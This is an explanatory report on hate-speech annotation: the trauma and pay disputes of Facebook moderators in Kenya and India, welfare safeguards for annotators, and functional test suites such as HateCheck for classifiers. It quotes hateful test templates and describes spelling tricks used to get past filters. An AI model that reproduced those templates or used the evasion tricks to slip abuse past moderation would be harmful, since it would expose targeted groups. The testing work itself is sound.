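The moderators diagnosed in Kenya reviewed both text and video, so nobody can tell how much each contributed to their diagnoses. Most of the worst incidents they described in court papers were videos. Fasica Berhane Gebrekidan, who moderated posts in Amharic, stood up and screamed when she first saw a killing in a live video, and had nightmares afterwards. She also said that insults, threats and derogatory words stayed in her head. A text-only project is probably much less dangerous than her job was, but it still carries some risk, particularly for annotators who belong to the group the posts attack.

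### Moderating Facebook from Nairobi

Sama, an outsourcing company based in San Francisco, moderated Facebook posts in Nairobi from March 2019 to March 2023. *In Nairobi's Silicon Savanna, African workers are taking on Big Tech* (Hellerstein, 2023) reports that Sama did most of Facebook's moderation for Africa. The Employment and Labour Relations Court's June 2023 ruling in *Arendse & 42 others v Meta Platforms, Inc & 3 others* summarises sworn statements from both sides, which had not been tested at trial.

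In April 2019, Mahlet Yilma Lemma applied from Ethiopia for a job as an Amharic-speaking call centre agent. Her offer letter called the job content moderation, but she says nobody explained what that meant until her training in Nairobi. Sama replied that the letter named the job, that trainees saw sample content, and that they could withdraw after a resilience test. Both accounts could be accurate. Lemma flew to Kenya four days after the date on her letter, so she had already moved countries when she saw the samples. Most of the moderators who sued were foreigners whose permits depended on the job.

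Lemma also said she had to handle 500 to 1,000 items a day, at an average of 60 seconds or less. Her instructions for videos were to watch the first and last 15 seconds. Sama denied putting moderators under time pressure and said 1,000 items a day was impossible, since it would have taken 16 hours. The 16-hour figure assumes that each item took a full minute. An eight-hour day with an hour and a half of breaks leaves time for 500 items at 47 seconds each, or 1,000 at 23 seconds.

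The two sides also describe the pay differently. Daniel Motaung, a South African who moderated content for Sama, says he earned about $2.20 an hour, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Kenya: Former employee sues Meta & its contractor Sama*. Sama has said it paid four times the local minimum wage and offered unlimited mental health support, according to Associated Press' *Former Meta contractor Sama to lay off more than 1,000 workers* (2026). Both statements about pay are correct if the minimum wage was about 55 cents an hour. Meta says it requires contractors to pay above the industry standard in each market, but that standard may be low because the industry competes on cheap labour. BehanBox's *India's AI boom runs on women's unpaid care and cognitive labour* (2026) describes this competition among Indian data-labelling vendors and says it lowers wages.

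### The diagnoses

In December 2024, the moderators' lawyers filed medical reports on more than 140 people. Dr Ian Kanyanya, head of mental health services at Kenyatta National Hospital in Nairobi, had diagnosed them with post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) and other conditions, as Stockwell (2024) reported in *Facebook inflicted 'lifelong trauma' on Kenyan content moderators, campaigners say*. The Standard's *The human cost of keeping social media clean* lists the other conditions as generalised anxiety disorder and major depressive disorder. Kanyanya examined the moderators about a year after they stopped the work. The Citizen's *PTSD, depression and anxiety* quotes an affidavit in which he said many were still in a precarious emotional state.

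These reports can't be used to estimate the rate of PTSD among moderators, because people who felt ill had more reason to join a lawsuit and see the psychiatrist. The number is still hard to dismiss, because if all 140 came from the 260 moderators whose jobs Sama ended in 2023, they would make up more than half of that group even if everyone else was healthy.

It is harder to say how much of the illness the job caused. Some moderators were refugees from war and may have arrived in Nairobi already traumatised. Sama argued that any insomnia or other complaints were unrelated to the work. Comparing these moderators with refugees who labelled photographs for Sama instead would help to settle this.

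Sama also told the court that moderators could blur images and videos, view them in black and white, and mute the sound. It said they had a scheduled session with a counsellor every two weeks and could ask for more at any time. Their medical insurance covered up to 1 million Kenyan shillings of hospital treatment but only 50,000 shillings (roughly $360 at the time) of outpatient care, which includes most therapy. Gebrekidan said that the cover barely paid for real treatment and that the counsellors mostly nodded and listened. Sama said the counsellors were accredited professionals and that nobody had reported using up the cover.

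### Where the court cases stand

Motaung sued Sama and Meta in 2022. Another 43 moderators sued in March 2023 after Sama announced the job cuts, and their group later grew to about 185. They accuse the companies of unfair dismissal, human trafficking and intentional harm to their mental health, among other things, and are seeking $1.6 billion.

Meta argued that Kenyan courts had no authority over it because it was a foreign company and did not employ the moderators. In September 2024 the Court of Appeal dismissed Meta's appeals and left the question of whether Meta was the employer to a full hearing (*Meta Platforms, Inc & 2 others v Motaung & 186 others*, 2024). On the same day the moderators lost a separate appeal, and the judges lifted orders that had kept them in their jobs while the case continued (Muthoni, *Loss and win for Meta and moderators*, 2024). Settlement talks had collapsed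 in October 2023, according to TRT World's *Meta can be sued over poor working conditions*.

The case has moved slowly since then. The court order described in allAfrica's April 2026 article *Kenya: Court Backs Facebook Moderators in Case Against Meta, Sama* only requires a Meta director to answer questions about an affidavit, though the headline makes it sound as though the moderators had won. The case was back in court on October 19, 2026, and the claims were still unproven, according to Radio Generation's *184 former Facebook moderators take Meta labour dispute to court* (2026). Another 30 former moderators are seeking 3.6 billion shillings (roughly $28 million) in a separate suit, according to Muthoni's *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims*.

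Data labellers in Nairobi also depend on Meta. After Sama stopped doing content moderation, it kept labelling AI training data for Meta. In April 2026, Sama announced that Meta was ending a major contract and that 1,108 people would lose their jobs.

### Moderating from rural India

In February 2026 the Guardian reported on women in rural India who review violent and sexual material to help train AI systems. The Siasat Daily's *The Indian women who watch Internet’s worst content so AI can moderate* summarises the report. Monsumi Murmu, aged 26, works from the veranda of her home in Jharkhand, one of the few places there with a mobile signal. She watches about 800 videos and images a day and earns about 20,000 rupees a month. (The Siasat Daily gives 800 as a minimum, while other summaries give it as a maximum.)

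If Murmu works 25 days a month, she earns about one rupee per item, or roughly one US cent. The earlier examples used a price about 20 times as high for hate-speech labels. Her work has features of both moderation and data labelling, and she does it at home, where no colleague is present to notice if something is wrong.

Conditions in Indian offices can be poor as well. Privacy International's *Content moderators struggle with working conditions* summarises a 2023 Guardian report on moderators in Hyderabad who earned less than £8 a day. They said the company's wellness coaches did little except move them to less disturbing material until they felt better.

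### Organising

In May 2023, more than 150 people who moderated for Meta, OpenAI and TikTok's owner ByteDance formed the African Content Moderators Union. It was the first of its kind on the continent, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Kenya content moderators filed a lawsuit against Meta alleging poor working conditions*, and an existing union of Kenyan communications workers supported it.

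Organising can be risky for people on short contracts. Motaung says Sama dismissed him for trying to start a union. The moderators who lost their jobs in 2023 say that Majorel, which took over the work, rejected them on Meta's instructions because they had worked for Sama. Majorel dismissed these claims as rumour and said that it alone decides whom to hire. Confidentiality agreements also isolate workers. Gebrekidan said hers stopped her from discussing the job even with her family.

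The Data Workers' Inquiry, a research project led by the sociologist Milagros Miceli, has workers investigate and write about their own workplaces. This can reveal problems that an outside researcher wouldn't know to ask about, though the participants may not be typical. In November 2026 The Oversight Lab, an African human rights organisation, called for compensation, investigations and tighter regulation of outsourcing, as Ngugi (2026) reports in *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators*.

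### What Meta's move to AI would change

Meta's March 2026 plan to hand more moderation to AI is more cautious than much of the coverage suggested. Meta said it would introduce the new systems over the next few years, once they consistently outperformed its current methods. It listed repeated reviews of graphic content among the jobs better suited to software. People would still make the most critical decisions, such as those on appeals over disabled accounts and reports to the police.

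The Financial Times reported that language models took over about half of Meta's requests for human review in 2025, and that Meta plans to pass 90% for some kinds of content by the end of 2026, according to The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*. The newspaper expects the change to save Meta billions of dollars a year. Meta disputes that cost is the reason and says the models make fewer mistakes. Remaining staff told the Guardian that some teams have shrunk to half or two-thirds of their former size, according to Dupré.

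Automated moderation means fewer people have to watch footage of killings. It may also help in languages that never had a reviewer, since even a mediocre model is better than a moderator who cannot read the post. Meta says its systems can adapt to local slang and code words and add capacity in any language, but it has published only averages. If a language accounts for 0.1% of decisions and its error rate doubles from 10% to 20%, the overall error rate rises by only 0.01 percentage points.

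Languages with few reviewers also have few past decisions to train a model on, and automation would mean people make fewer new ones. Suppose a language has two reviewers who each make 500 decisions a day. If software takes over 90% of the work, the reviewers make only 100 decisions a day between them, spread across scams, nudity, violence and hate. The company would then have few human decisions to help it notice a new insult or see that the model is getting an old one wrong.

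Mistakes of this kind can have terrible consequences. In 2021, Facebook users in Ethiopia called Meareg Amare, a Tigrayan chemistry professor, a "snake" and a threat to the Amhara community. Three weeks after the first post, a group of men shot him dead outside his home. His son and others are suing Meta in Kenya, alleging that its algorithms amplified hateful posts. Gathimba (2026) describes the case, which is separate from the labour disputes, in *Meta Returns to Kenya's High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia*. Because "snake" is an ordinary word, people need to know the local conflict to recognise it as a threat.

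### Whether poor conditions produce poor labels

Tired, rushed and frightened people presumably make more mistakes, and the best evidence here is on speed. University of Queensland's *Judgement call* (2025) reports research on moderators in India who assess around 1,500 items in an eight-hour shift, or one every 19 seconds. They often deal first with whatever takes the least time, which can leave harmful posts up and take harmless ones down. Labels made this way would be least reliable on sarcasm, coded words and counter-speech, which take longest to understand. A rule of watching only the start and end of a video causes a different error, because moderators miss any hate in the middle.

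A research project that pays per post can pressure annotators to rush. At $0.20 per post, an annotator who spends two minutes on each difficult tweet earns $6 an hour, while one who spends 20 seconds on each earns $36.

The argument about turnover is weaker. Lemma's training lasted a month, so a firm that replaces its whole staff loses a lot of experience. Replacing annotators mid-project could also change what the labels mean. If a strict annotator were replaced by a lenient one, as could easily have happened with Bazaid and Zubiaga's Moroccan panel, sexism would appear to have fallen. The Kenyan court papers record job losses but not any change in accuracy, so the effect of turnover on labels remains a reasonable guess.

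Numbing is the least certain of the three. Miceli, quoted by The Siasat Daily, considers it a key characteristic of moderation work, and Gebrekidan said she became desensitised to graphic material over time. A numbed annotator might stop noticing milder hate, but one who is anxious after months of abuse might see threats everywhere and label too much as hate.

A team can check quite cheaply whether its annotators' labeling changes over time. It can give each annotator the same 50 posts in the first week and again in the last, and compare the labels. If the share marked hateful has drifted, the team can relabel the affected batches. It can also compare labels from the first and last half hour of each session, and shorten the sessions if the later labels contradict the earlier ones more often.

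### A procedure for a small project

1. Get consent before anyone gives up another job or travels. The team should explain in the annotator's own language which groups the posts attack, how bad the posts are, and what the labels will train. It should show ten real examples and allow several days to decide. A job title such as "language specialist" on its own would repeat the problem with the call centre advert.
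2. Pay by the hour, against a local benchmark that the team names and publishes. An estimate of a living wage, or what local translators earn, is better than a multiple of the minimum wage, which can sound generous and still be very little. If the platform only allows payment per post, the team should time a pilot batch and set the price from that.
3. Limit the hours. Two hours of abusive posts a day, with neutral posts mixed in, is a cautious starting point. The settings that Sama listed are of little use for text, because nobody can label a blurred sentence. A text project can hide attached images and links, and warn annotators before a batch on a particular subject, such as sexual violence.
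4. Let people skip a post, or leave the project, without losing pay for the hours they have booked. Skipped posts should go to another annotator who is willing to read them. If the team simply drops them, the dataset will lose some of its worst hate speech.
5. Arrange counselling with someone who speaks the language, does not report to the project's managers, and can refer people to a psychologist or psychiatrist. It should continue after the work ends, since many of the Kenyan moderators were still unwell a year later. Sama promised a year of support after the last working day.
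6. Keep confidentiality agreements narrow. Annotators may have to protect the identity of the people who wrote the posts, but they should be free to talk to their families, doctors and unions about the job.
7. Ask annotators how they want to receive credit. Some will want their names in the paper, or authorship if they helped to write the guidelines. Others may need to stay anonymous. Ethiopian moderators told the Kenyan court that people whose posts they had removed wanted revenge. The team should store names separately from labels and let annotators change their minds before publication.

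These precautions are relatively inexpensive. Suppose three annotators each label the same 5,000 posts, at 60 posts an hour and $12 an hour. The labelling costs $3,000. Paid breaks for a tenth of that time add $300, and four counselling sessions per annotator, at an invented price of $30 a session, add $360. The total is $3,660, or about 24 cents per judgement. The limit of two hours a day adds nothing to wages, but the work takes 42 working days instead of about 10.

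The evidence for most of these steps comes from workers' accounts of what went wrong, and from common sense, more than from measured results. Sama says it offered warnings, adjustable images and regular counselling, yet a psychiatrist diagnosed more than 140 of its former moderators. Without a comparison group, it is impossible to tell whether those measures helped. The case for hourly pay and the right to skip is stronger, because they remove a pressure directly and don't depend on a psychological effect. A team could add to the evidence by asking annotators a few questions about sleep and mood before, during and after the project. Three people are too few to show much, so the team could publish their answers together with those from other projects.

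## Running functional tests on a classifier

Teams usually test a newly trained classifier first on held-out posts from the same dataset. A good score can hide simple errors, because the training and held-out posts come from the same searches and annotators, so a shortcut that works on one set usually works on the other. Suppose a team searched for posts about immigrants and most of the results were hateful. A classifier that flags every mention of immigrants would score well on the held-out posts, but it would also flag "I love immigrants".

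An average score can hide a classifier's errors on uncommon kinds of post, such as counter-speech. Functional tests look for these errors by testing each kind of post separately. The method comes from software engineering, where testers give a program chosen inputs and check its outputs.

### How HateCheck works

In *HATECHECK*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) wrote functional tests for English classifiers. To decide what to test, they reviewed earlier research and interviewed 21 employees of 16 British, German and American organisations that deal with online hate. Several interviewees worried about systems flagging people who quote abuse to condemn it. The researchers listed 59 abilities, which they call functions, and kept 29. They dropped functions that needed context beyond the post or involved content, such as humour, where people disagree about what is hateful.

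Eighteen of the functions cover ways of expressing hate, including threats, slurs and deliberate misspellings. The other 11 cover posts that look like hate speech but aren't. The researchers wrote each of these by changing a hateful case as little as possible. The finished set has 3,728 cases, averaging about nine words each.

The table shows some of these contrasts, with results for BERT, an older Google language model. The researchers had fine-tuned it on the English tweets that Davidson and colleagues labelled, and its macro F1 on held-out tweets was 70.8. Each percentage is the share of cases of that kind that the classifier got right.

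| Hateful case | Right | Non-hateful contrast | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I hate [group]." | 89% | "I love [group]." | 22% |
| "[Group] should all be killed." | 91% | "No [group] deserves to die." | 13% |
| "[Group] are scum." | 91% | "Statements like '[group] are scum' are deeply hurtful." | 27% |
| "All [group] like them are vile." | 89% | "All cocktails like these are vile." | 88% |

The classifier correctly labeled sentences about cocktails as not hateful. However, it usually labeled sentences that mentioned a protected group as hateful, even when they praised the group. Its macro F1 of 70.8 does not show this pattern of errors.

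The classifier also got only 35% of the cases about women right, compared with 69–74% for each of the other six groups. A second BERT classifier, fine-tuned on a different collection of tweets, did worst on cases about disabled people, getting 37% right. The two classifiers had the same design, so the difference probably comes from their training data.

### What Multilingual HateCheck contains

Multilingual HateCheck extends these tests to Arabic, Dutch, French, German, Hindi, Italian, Mandarin, Polish, Portuguese and Spanish. It has 36,582 cases, about 70% of them hateful. Röttger and colleagues recruited native speakers to write the cases, all of whom had researched or labelled hate speech before. The writers started from the English cases but could change them freely, because idioms, slurs and swear words often make no sense when translated literally.

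The suite covers 34 functions, but no language has all of them. All ten languages share 22, and the other 12 concern spelling tricks that people use to get past filters.

| Languages | Spelling tests | Functions in total |
|---|---|---|
| The eight others | Swapped letters, missing letters, missing spaces, added spaces, digits in place of letters | 27 |
| Arabic | Added spaces, Latin characters in place of Arabic ones, repeated letters, alternative spellings, Arabizi | 27 |
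| Mandarin | Characters with the same sound, characters split into their parts, Pinyin | 25 |

Arabizi is Arabic written in Latin letters and digits, and Pinyin is the standard way of writing Mandarin in Latin letters. In one Mandarin case, the writer replaces the character for "kill" with the character for "sand", which sounds the same. A reader understands the threat immediately, but a filter that looks for the usual character would miss it.

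The experts left out two of the English functions, one for slurs that also have a harmless meaning and one for slurs that a group has reclaimed, because most of the ten languages have no direct equivalents. Anyone writing tests for Hausa would want to restore something like the first function to cover words such as *aboki*.

### How templates work

Most of the cases come from templates, which are sentences with a slot for a group or a slur. A Dutch template meaning "I hate [group]" produces these cases, among others:

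| Group | Completed case |
|---|---|
| Women | Ik haat vrouwen |
| Muslims | Ik haat moslims |
| Immigrants | Ik haat immigranten |
| Trans people | Ik haat transgenders |

Only the group changes between the rows, so any difference in results comes from how the classifier treats the group's name. With separately collected posts, results could also differ because abuse of Muslims was more obvious in those posts than abuse of women.

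German needs more detailed slots because articles, and some nouns, change with their role in the sentence. "The Jew" is *der Jude* as the subject of a sentence but *den Juden* as its direct object, while "the woman" is *die Frau* in both positions. If the software always inserted the subject form, many sentences about Jews would be ungrammatical while the matching sentences about women would be correct. A classifier might then do worse on the sentences about Jews because of the grammar. The German templates specify gender, number and case for each slot to prevent this.

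The tests in each language cover seven groups, which the researchers chose to suit the places where people speak it. The Hindi cases include lower-caste people and people from north-east India, and the Spanish and Portuguese ones include Indigenous people. A team can add a group by putting its name into the slots in the test templates. A native speaker should read the resulting sentences, since one that sounds natural about immigrants may sound absurd about women.

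### The XTC demonstration

To show what the suite could reveal, Röttger and colleagues fine-tuned XLM-T on Spanish, Italian and Portuguese tweets together and called the resulting classifier XTC. It was strong for 2022, with better held-out scores than those in the papers that introduced the three datasets. The table compares its macro F1 scores with those of classifiers that the team fine-tuned on one language each.

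| Language | One language, held-out tweets | One language, functional tests | XTC, held-out tweets | XTC, functional tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 84.0 | 64.4 | 84.7 | 69.5 |
| Italian | 73.2 | 53.6 | 76.3 | 69.6 |
| Portuguese | 75.3 | 64.2 | 73.3 | 68.5 |

XTC scored 15 points lower on the Spanish tests than on held-out Spanish tweets. Some drop is expected, because the experts wrote the test cases to be difficult for classifiers that rely on keywords.

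Comparing the classifiers is more useful. Adding the other two languages to the training data raised the held-out score in Italian by 3 points and the functional test score by 16. In Portuguese, the held-out score fell by 2 points while the functional test score rose by 4. A team that looked only at held-out tweets would have kept the Portuguese-only classifier, which was worse at nearly everything the suite tests.

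XTC performed worst on negated hate and counter-speech. It correctly classified 10.0% of the negated hate cases in Hindi and no more than 44% in any language. One such case, in Polish, urges people not to stand by while others murder disabled people. XTC correctly classified 9.6% of the Arabic counter-speech that refers to hate without quoting it. A platform that deleted everything XTC flagged would have removed most of that counter-speech.

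### How to read the scores

XTC correctly classified 96.4% of the Hindi cases that say a group should be harmed or killed, but a classifier that calls everything hateful would score 100% on the same cases. A result on a hateful test means very little without the result on a similar non-hateful test for comparison.

The easiest way to do this is to convert the scores into the share of cases that the classifier flagged as hateful. For a non-hateful test, this is 100 minus the accuracy. These are the figures for XTC in three languages:

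| Content of the cases | Correct label | Hindi | Italian | Polish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saying a group should be harmed | Hateful | 96% | 91% | 84% |
| Negated hate | Not hateful | 90% | 66% | 65% |
| Strong dislike of a group | Hateful | 75% | 75% | 68% |
| Praise for a group | Not hateful | 60% | 19% | 26% |
| Hate with a swear word | Hateful | 80% | 80% | 79% |
| Swearing without hate | Not hateful | 43% | 21% | 8% |

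XTC flagged dislike equally often in Hindi and Italian. In Italian it flagged praise much less often than dislike, so it could mostly tell them apart, but in Hindi it also flagged 60% of the praise. It could hardly distinguish Hindi threats from negated hate.

A classifier can also have the opposite fault. SiftNinja, a commercial moderation product that Röttger and colleagues tested in English, labelled nearly everything non-hateful. As a result, it was right on every positive statement about a group but on only 8% of the cases expressing hatred of a group.

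Overall scores need a baseline too. The first three rows below follow from the mix of classes in the whole suite, which varies slightly by language.

| Classifier | F1, hateful | F1, not hateful | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls everything hateful | 82 | 0 | 41 |
| Calls nothing hateful | 0 | 46 | 23 |
| Tosses a coin | 58 | 38 | 48 |
| XTC, Hindi | 79 | 38 | 58 |
| XTC, Italian | 82 | 58 | 70 |

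Hate is rare in real posts, so the score for the hateful class is the one to check there. But most cases in this suite are hateful, so a classifier that flags everything gets an F1 of 82 for that class. XTC scored lower than that in seven of the ten languages. Its F1 for non-hateful Hindi cases was no better than random guessing, which the macro F1 of 58 partly obscures.

A stricter method is to score cases in pairs. According to *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026), the published links between English HateCheck cases produce 2,046 pairs, 600 of which contain two cases with different labels. If a classifier gets credit for such a pair only when it labels both cases correctly, one that labels everything hateful scores zero on these pairs.

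XTC flagged too much in Hindi and Arabic and too little in Polish and Spanish, where it caught only 43% of the hateful cases with slurs. A team could partly correct this by setting a different cut-off for each language, but only if hateful cases tend to score higher than the non-hateful ones that resemble them. If Hindi threats and negated threats get about the same scores, raising the cut-off to stop flagging the negated threats would also stop flagging the real ones.

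Finally, the team should break the results down by group, because an overall score can hide differences between groups. XTC's macro F1 on French was 67.6 overall, but on cases that were identical except for the group, it was 70.9 for women and 56.4 for gay people.

### Results for language models

In *Evaluating ChatGPT's Performance for Multilingual and Emoji-based Hate Speech Detection*, Das, Pandey and Mukherjee (2023) gave GPT-3.5 a definition of hate speech and ran it on the whole suite. The model was nearly perfect on most of the hateful tests. The table shows the percentage of cases that GPT-3.5 and XTC each got right on four non-hateful tests.

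| Test | Arabic, XTC | Arabic, GPT-3.5 | Hindi, XTC | Hindi, GPT-3.5 | German, XTC | German, GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Praise for a group | 48 | 78 | 40 | 61 | 59 | 94 |
| Negated hate | 18 | 41 | 10 | 34 | 29 | 92 |
| Counter-speech that quotes hate | 10 | 1 | 17 | 8 | 32 | 21 |
| Counter-speech that refers to hate | 10 | 13 | 14 | 4 | 35 | 34 |

GPT-3.5 was far better at negation and praise, especially in German, but no better at counter-speech, possibly because it classified the quoted words instead of the whole sentence. It also gave no label for 20% of the cases in Arabizi, sometimes responding that it was an English language model. A team has to decide in advance what happens to posts the model doesn't label, since leaving them up by default would reward anyone who writes abuse in Arabizi.

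Das and colleagues also ran the original English tests. GPT-3.5 did better on these, but it was right on only 41% of the counter-speech that quotes hate. On abuse of groups that are not protected, such as professions, it was right 76% of the time in English and between 35% and 55% in the other ten languages. Its overall scores were lowest in Hindi (67) and Arabic (72), the two languages where XTC also did worst.

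Commercial systems differ in how they treat slurs in positive sentences. *AI platforms are inconsistent detecting hate speech*, from the Annenberg School for Communication, reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Mistral's moderation service flagged slurs even in sentences praising the targeted group, while other systems gave more weight to the overall sentiment. The stricter systems would suit a platform that bans slurs in any context.

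All these models are old by late 2026. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* covers more recent ones, including DeepSeek Flash and GLM-5.3-Flash, but only in English. *SEAHateCheck* runs similar tests on newer models in Southeast Asian languages. A team choosing a model now should run the suite itself, which takes only about 3,400 to 3,800 short prompts per language.

### What the tests cannot show

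Functional tests can reveal a classifier's weaknesses, but passing them is little evidence that it works well. The test cases are short, clear and free of sarcasm, and each is presented without context, so a classifier could get all of them right and still fail on a reply that is hateful only because of the post above it. Röttger and colleagues therefore recommend the suite as a supplement to tests on real posts, where hate is also much rarer than in the suite.

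The number of cases makes the results look more precise than they are. In the English version, 140 cases test explicit hatred of a group, but these are about 20 sentences, each repeated for seven groups. If a classifier misreads one sentence, it may lose 5 percentage points on that test.

Scores are also not strictly comparable between languages. Experts adapted the sentences separately for each language, and the spelling tests and target groups differ. The Hindi cases are written in Latin letters, the Arabic cases are in Egyptian Arabic, and the Spanish cases are in Argentinian Spanish. XTC's poor result in Hindi may be partly due to the script, so it may not apply to posts in Devanagari, the usual Hindi script. Annotators also rejected many of the French labels, but the suite marks those cases, so anyone can recalculate the scores without them.

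The labels follow one definition of hate speech. "Death to all capitalists" counts as non-hateful in the English version because capitalists are not a protected group. Tonneau and colleagues, who included political hate, would probably have labelled it differently, and many platforms would remove it as a threat. As with a borrowed dataset, a team should first relabel or drop any cases that conflict with its own definition.

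### Training on the tests

When a classifier fails on counter-speech, developers may want to add the test cases to its training data. In *Checking HATECHECK*, Luz de Araujo and Roth (2022) tried this by fine-tuning BERT on English tweets and then on part of HateCheck. They held out different parts of the suite to see how well the improvement generalized to unseen tests.

| What they held back | Change in accuracy on it after training on the rest |
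|---|---|
| Random cases | Large improvement |
| All cases about one group | Improvement |
| All cases for one function | Smaller improvement |
| A whole class of related functions, such as everything on negation | No clear change |

Random cases are a poor check because they share templates with the training cases. A classifier trained on "I hate women" can easily classify "I hate Muslims". The last row is the most informative because it shows that the classifier did not get better at recognising kinds of language missing from its training.

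After extra training on HateCheck cases, the classifier's macro F1 on held-out tweets fell significantly. One of those tweets was a harmless request for a scholarship, written with spaces between the letters. The classifier gave it a 98% probability of being non-hateful before the extra training and 1% afterwards. Every HateCheck case with spaced-out letters is hateful, so the classifier had learned to treat the spacing itself as a sign of hate.

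Luz de Araujo and Roth always trained on the tweets before the tests, so the classifier may have forgotten some of what it had learned from the tweets. Mixing the two in training might do less damage, but the team could still no longer use those test cases to measure progress. It is safer to collect real counter-speech, label it, add it to the training data and leave the suite untouched.

Language models may have learned from the test cases, since these have been public for years and developers train on large amounts of web text. To check, a team can ask a native speaker to write 20 new sentences for each of the most important functions and keep them private. If a model does much worse on the new sentences than on the published cases, its score on the published cases is probably too high.

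## Functional tests for low-resource languages

Multilingual HateCheck covers ten languages, most of them widely spoken and well supplied with data, so it can't be used to test a classifier for Hausa or Nepali. Three other suites apply the same method to more languages. *HateCheckHIn* (Das, Saha and colleagues, 2022) covers Hindi, including posts that mix it with English. *SGHateCheck* (Ng, Prakash and colleagues, 2024) covers four languages of Singapore, and *SEAHateCheck* (March 2026) adds four from nearby countries.

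### Which languages have a suite

| Suite | Languages | Functions per language | Cases | Who wrote the cases | Translated from English? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HateCheck (2021) | English | 29 | 3,728 | The researchers | No |
| Multilingual HateCheck (2022) | Arabic, Dutch, French, German, Hindi, Italian, Mandarin, Polish, Portuguese, Spanish | 25–27 | 36,582 | Native-speaking experts | Freely adapted |
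| HateCheckHIn (2022) | Hindi, partly mixed with English | 34 | 5,884 | Researchers who read and write Hindi | No, but 28 of the functions come from HateCheck |
| SGHateCheck (2024) | Malay, Mandarin, Singlish, Tamil | 21–28 | 21,152 | Translation software and bilingual translators | Mostly, with the Mandarin taken from Multilingual HateCheck |
| SEAHateCheck (2026) | Indonesian, Tagalog, Thai, Vietnamese | 22 | 35,748, plus 19,802 written by a language model | Language models and native-speaking translators | Yes, apart from the model-written cases |

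Together, the suites cover 16 languages besides English, or 17 counting Singlish, the colloquial English of Singapore. By a generous count, only six or seven of these are low-resource. Most of the languages in Multilingual HateCheck are not, and *SEAHateCheck*, which calls its four languages low-resource, attributes good results in Indonesian and Vietnamese partly to their strong presence online.

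No functional test suite appears to exist for any sub-Saharan African language, any Turkic language, Bengali, Sinhala or Nepali. The table may be incomplete, especially for Indigenous languages, Korean, Japanese, Persian and Ukrainian.

Several languages without a functional test suite do have labelled posts. *A Survey on Automatic Online Hate Speech Detection in Low-Resource Languages* lists a Nepali dataset of more than 15,000 comments and posts and a Bengali dataset of about the same size, and Muhammad and colleagues labelled tweets in 15 African languages. A team can therefore train a Hausa classifier and score it on held-out tweets, but it has no ready-made test for whether the classifier mistakes counter-speech for hate.

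The closest African resource is the African Trust and Safety LLM Benchmark, released in July 2026. According to tech.africa's *African crowd builds 4,216 AI safety tests in 8 languages*, 320 people submitted more than 42,000 attempts to make a language model misbehave, and 4,216 passed validation. A third of these are in Swahili and only 3.3% in Amharic. The tests measure how a chatbot responds to a harmful request, not whether a classifier can recognise hate, but they show that hundreds of people can write test material in African languages within a few months.

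### Testing mixed Hindi and English

HateCheckHIn has six functions that no other suite in the table includes. They cover posts that mix Hindi with English, or Devanagari script with Latin letters. Das and colleagues used them to test two classifiers based on mBERT, each fine-tuned on a different Hindi dataset, and Perspective API as it was in December 2021. The table shows the percentage of hateful cases that each system detected.

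| How the post is written | First mBERT classifier | Second mBERT classifier | Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi in Devanagari | 69 | 53 | 70 |
| Hindi in Latin letters | 0 | 59 | 25 |
| Hindi in Latin letters, slur in Devanagari | 0 | 59 | 9 |
| Hindi in Devanagari, slur in Latin letters | 33 | 34 | 19 |
| English in Devanagari | 13 | 1 | 24 |
| Hindi and English, each in its own script | 49 | 47 | 66 |
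| Hindi and English, both in Latin letters | 5 | 65 | 46 |

The first classifier missed all 310 hateful posts in the second row. Many people type Hindi on an English keyboard, and the classifier would have missed their hateful posts even if they weren't trying to evade it.

These six functions have a serious gap because all 1,130 of their cases are hateful. The second classifier may have scored 65% only because it often flags text it doesn't understand. A team that copies the idea should also write harmless mixed posts.

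The suite also includes groups relevant to India, such as Dalits, who are at the bottom of the caste system. Perspective was right on 80% of the cases about gay people and 54% of those about Dalits.

### How the Southeast Asian suite was made

*SEAHateCheck* selected its protected groups with two experts per country, who had backgrounds in sociology and linguistics and used national legislation as a guide. The lists for Indonesia, the Philippines, Thailand and Vietnam all include religion, ethnicity, and gender or sexual orientation. Disability is included for every country except Indonesia, age for Thailand and Vietnam, HIV status for the Philippines and Vietnam, and vulnerable workers only for Thailand. *SEAHateCheck* acknowledges that laws can lag behind in recognizing vulnerable groups.

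The team then translated 655 English templates. For Indonesian, they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on 27 templates that people had already translated, then used it to translate the full set. Two native speakers reviewed the output line by line and replaced sentences that were too literal or too formal.

For Tagalog, Thai and Vietnamese, the team used GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro to help translate the templates in three stages. First, two translators per language, advised by local experts, settled one template for each of the 22 functions. These templates served as examples in the prompt for the next 100, and some of those 100 served as examples for the rest. The translators could accept a draft, edit it or write their own.

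Ng and colleagues report that translators on the Singaporean suite had to write 209 of 671 Malay templates from scratch. In Tamil, the translators wrote 227 and took 193 from ChatGPT. Newer models' output would presumably need less correction, but a team working in a smaller language should still plan for a lot of rewriting.

Software then filled the slots in the Southeast Asian templates with groups and slurs, producing from 8,190 cases in Indonesian to 10,319 in Vietnamese. Three native speakers per language checked almost half of the cases. They labelled each case hateful, non-hateful or nonsensical, and flagged any that sounded unnatural or needed more context. A case counted as high quality only if all three gave it the intended label and none flagged it.

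In discussions, the annotators raised problems that the labels alone would not explain. People from Jakarta and Surabaya disagreed about whether the ordinary Indonesian word for "and" was too formal. Some harmless Thai sentences sounded aggressive, and some Thai slurs weren't rude enough to make a sentence hateful. A Vietnamese sentence about refusing to date members of a group made no sense as hate speech when the software inserted "children" as the group.

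### Cases written by a language model

Templates produce stiff, repetitive sentences, so the team also had SEA-LION, a model for Southeast Asian languages, write 19,802 new cases. They chose SEA-LION because it refused fewer requests than the alternative. In each prompt, they included three to five checked cases for one function and one type of group, and asked for casual local language. The generated cases were about 50% longer than the template cases and included more slang.

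| Share judged high quality | Indonesian | Tagalog | Thai | Vietnamese | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Template cases | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| Model-written cases | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.72 |

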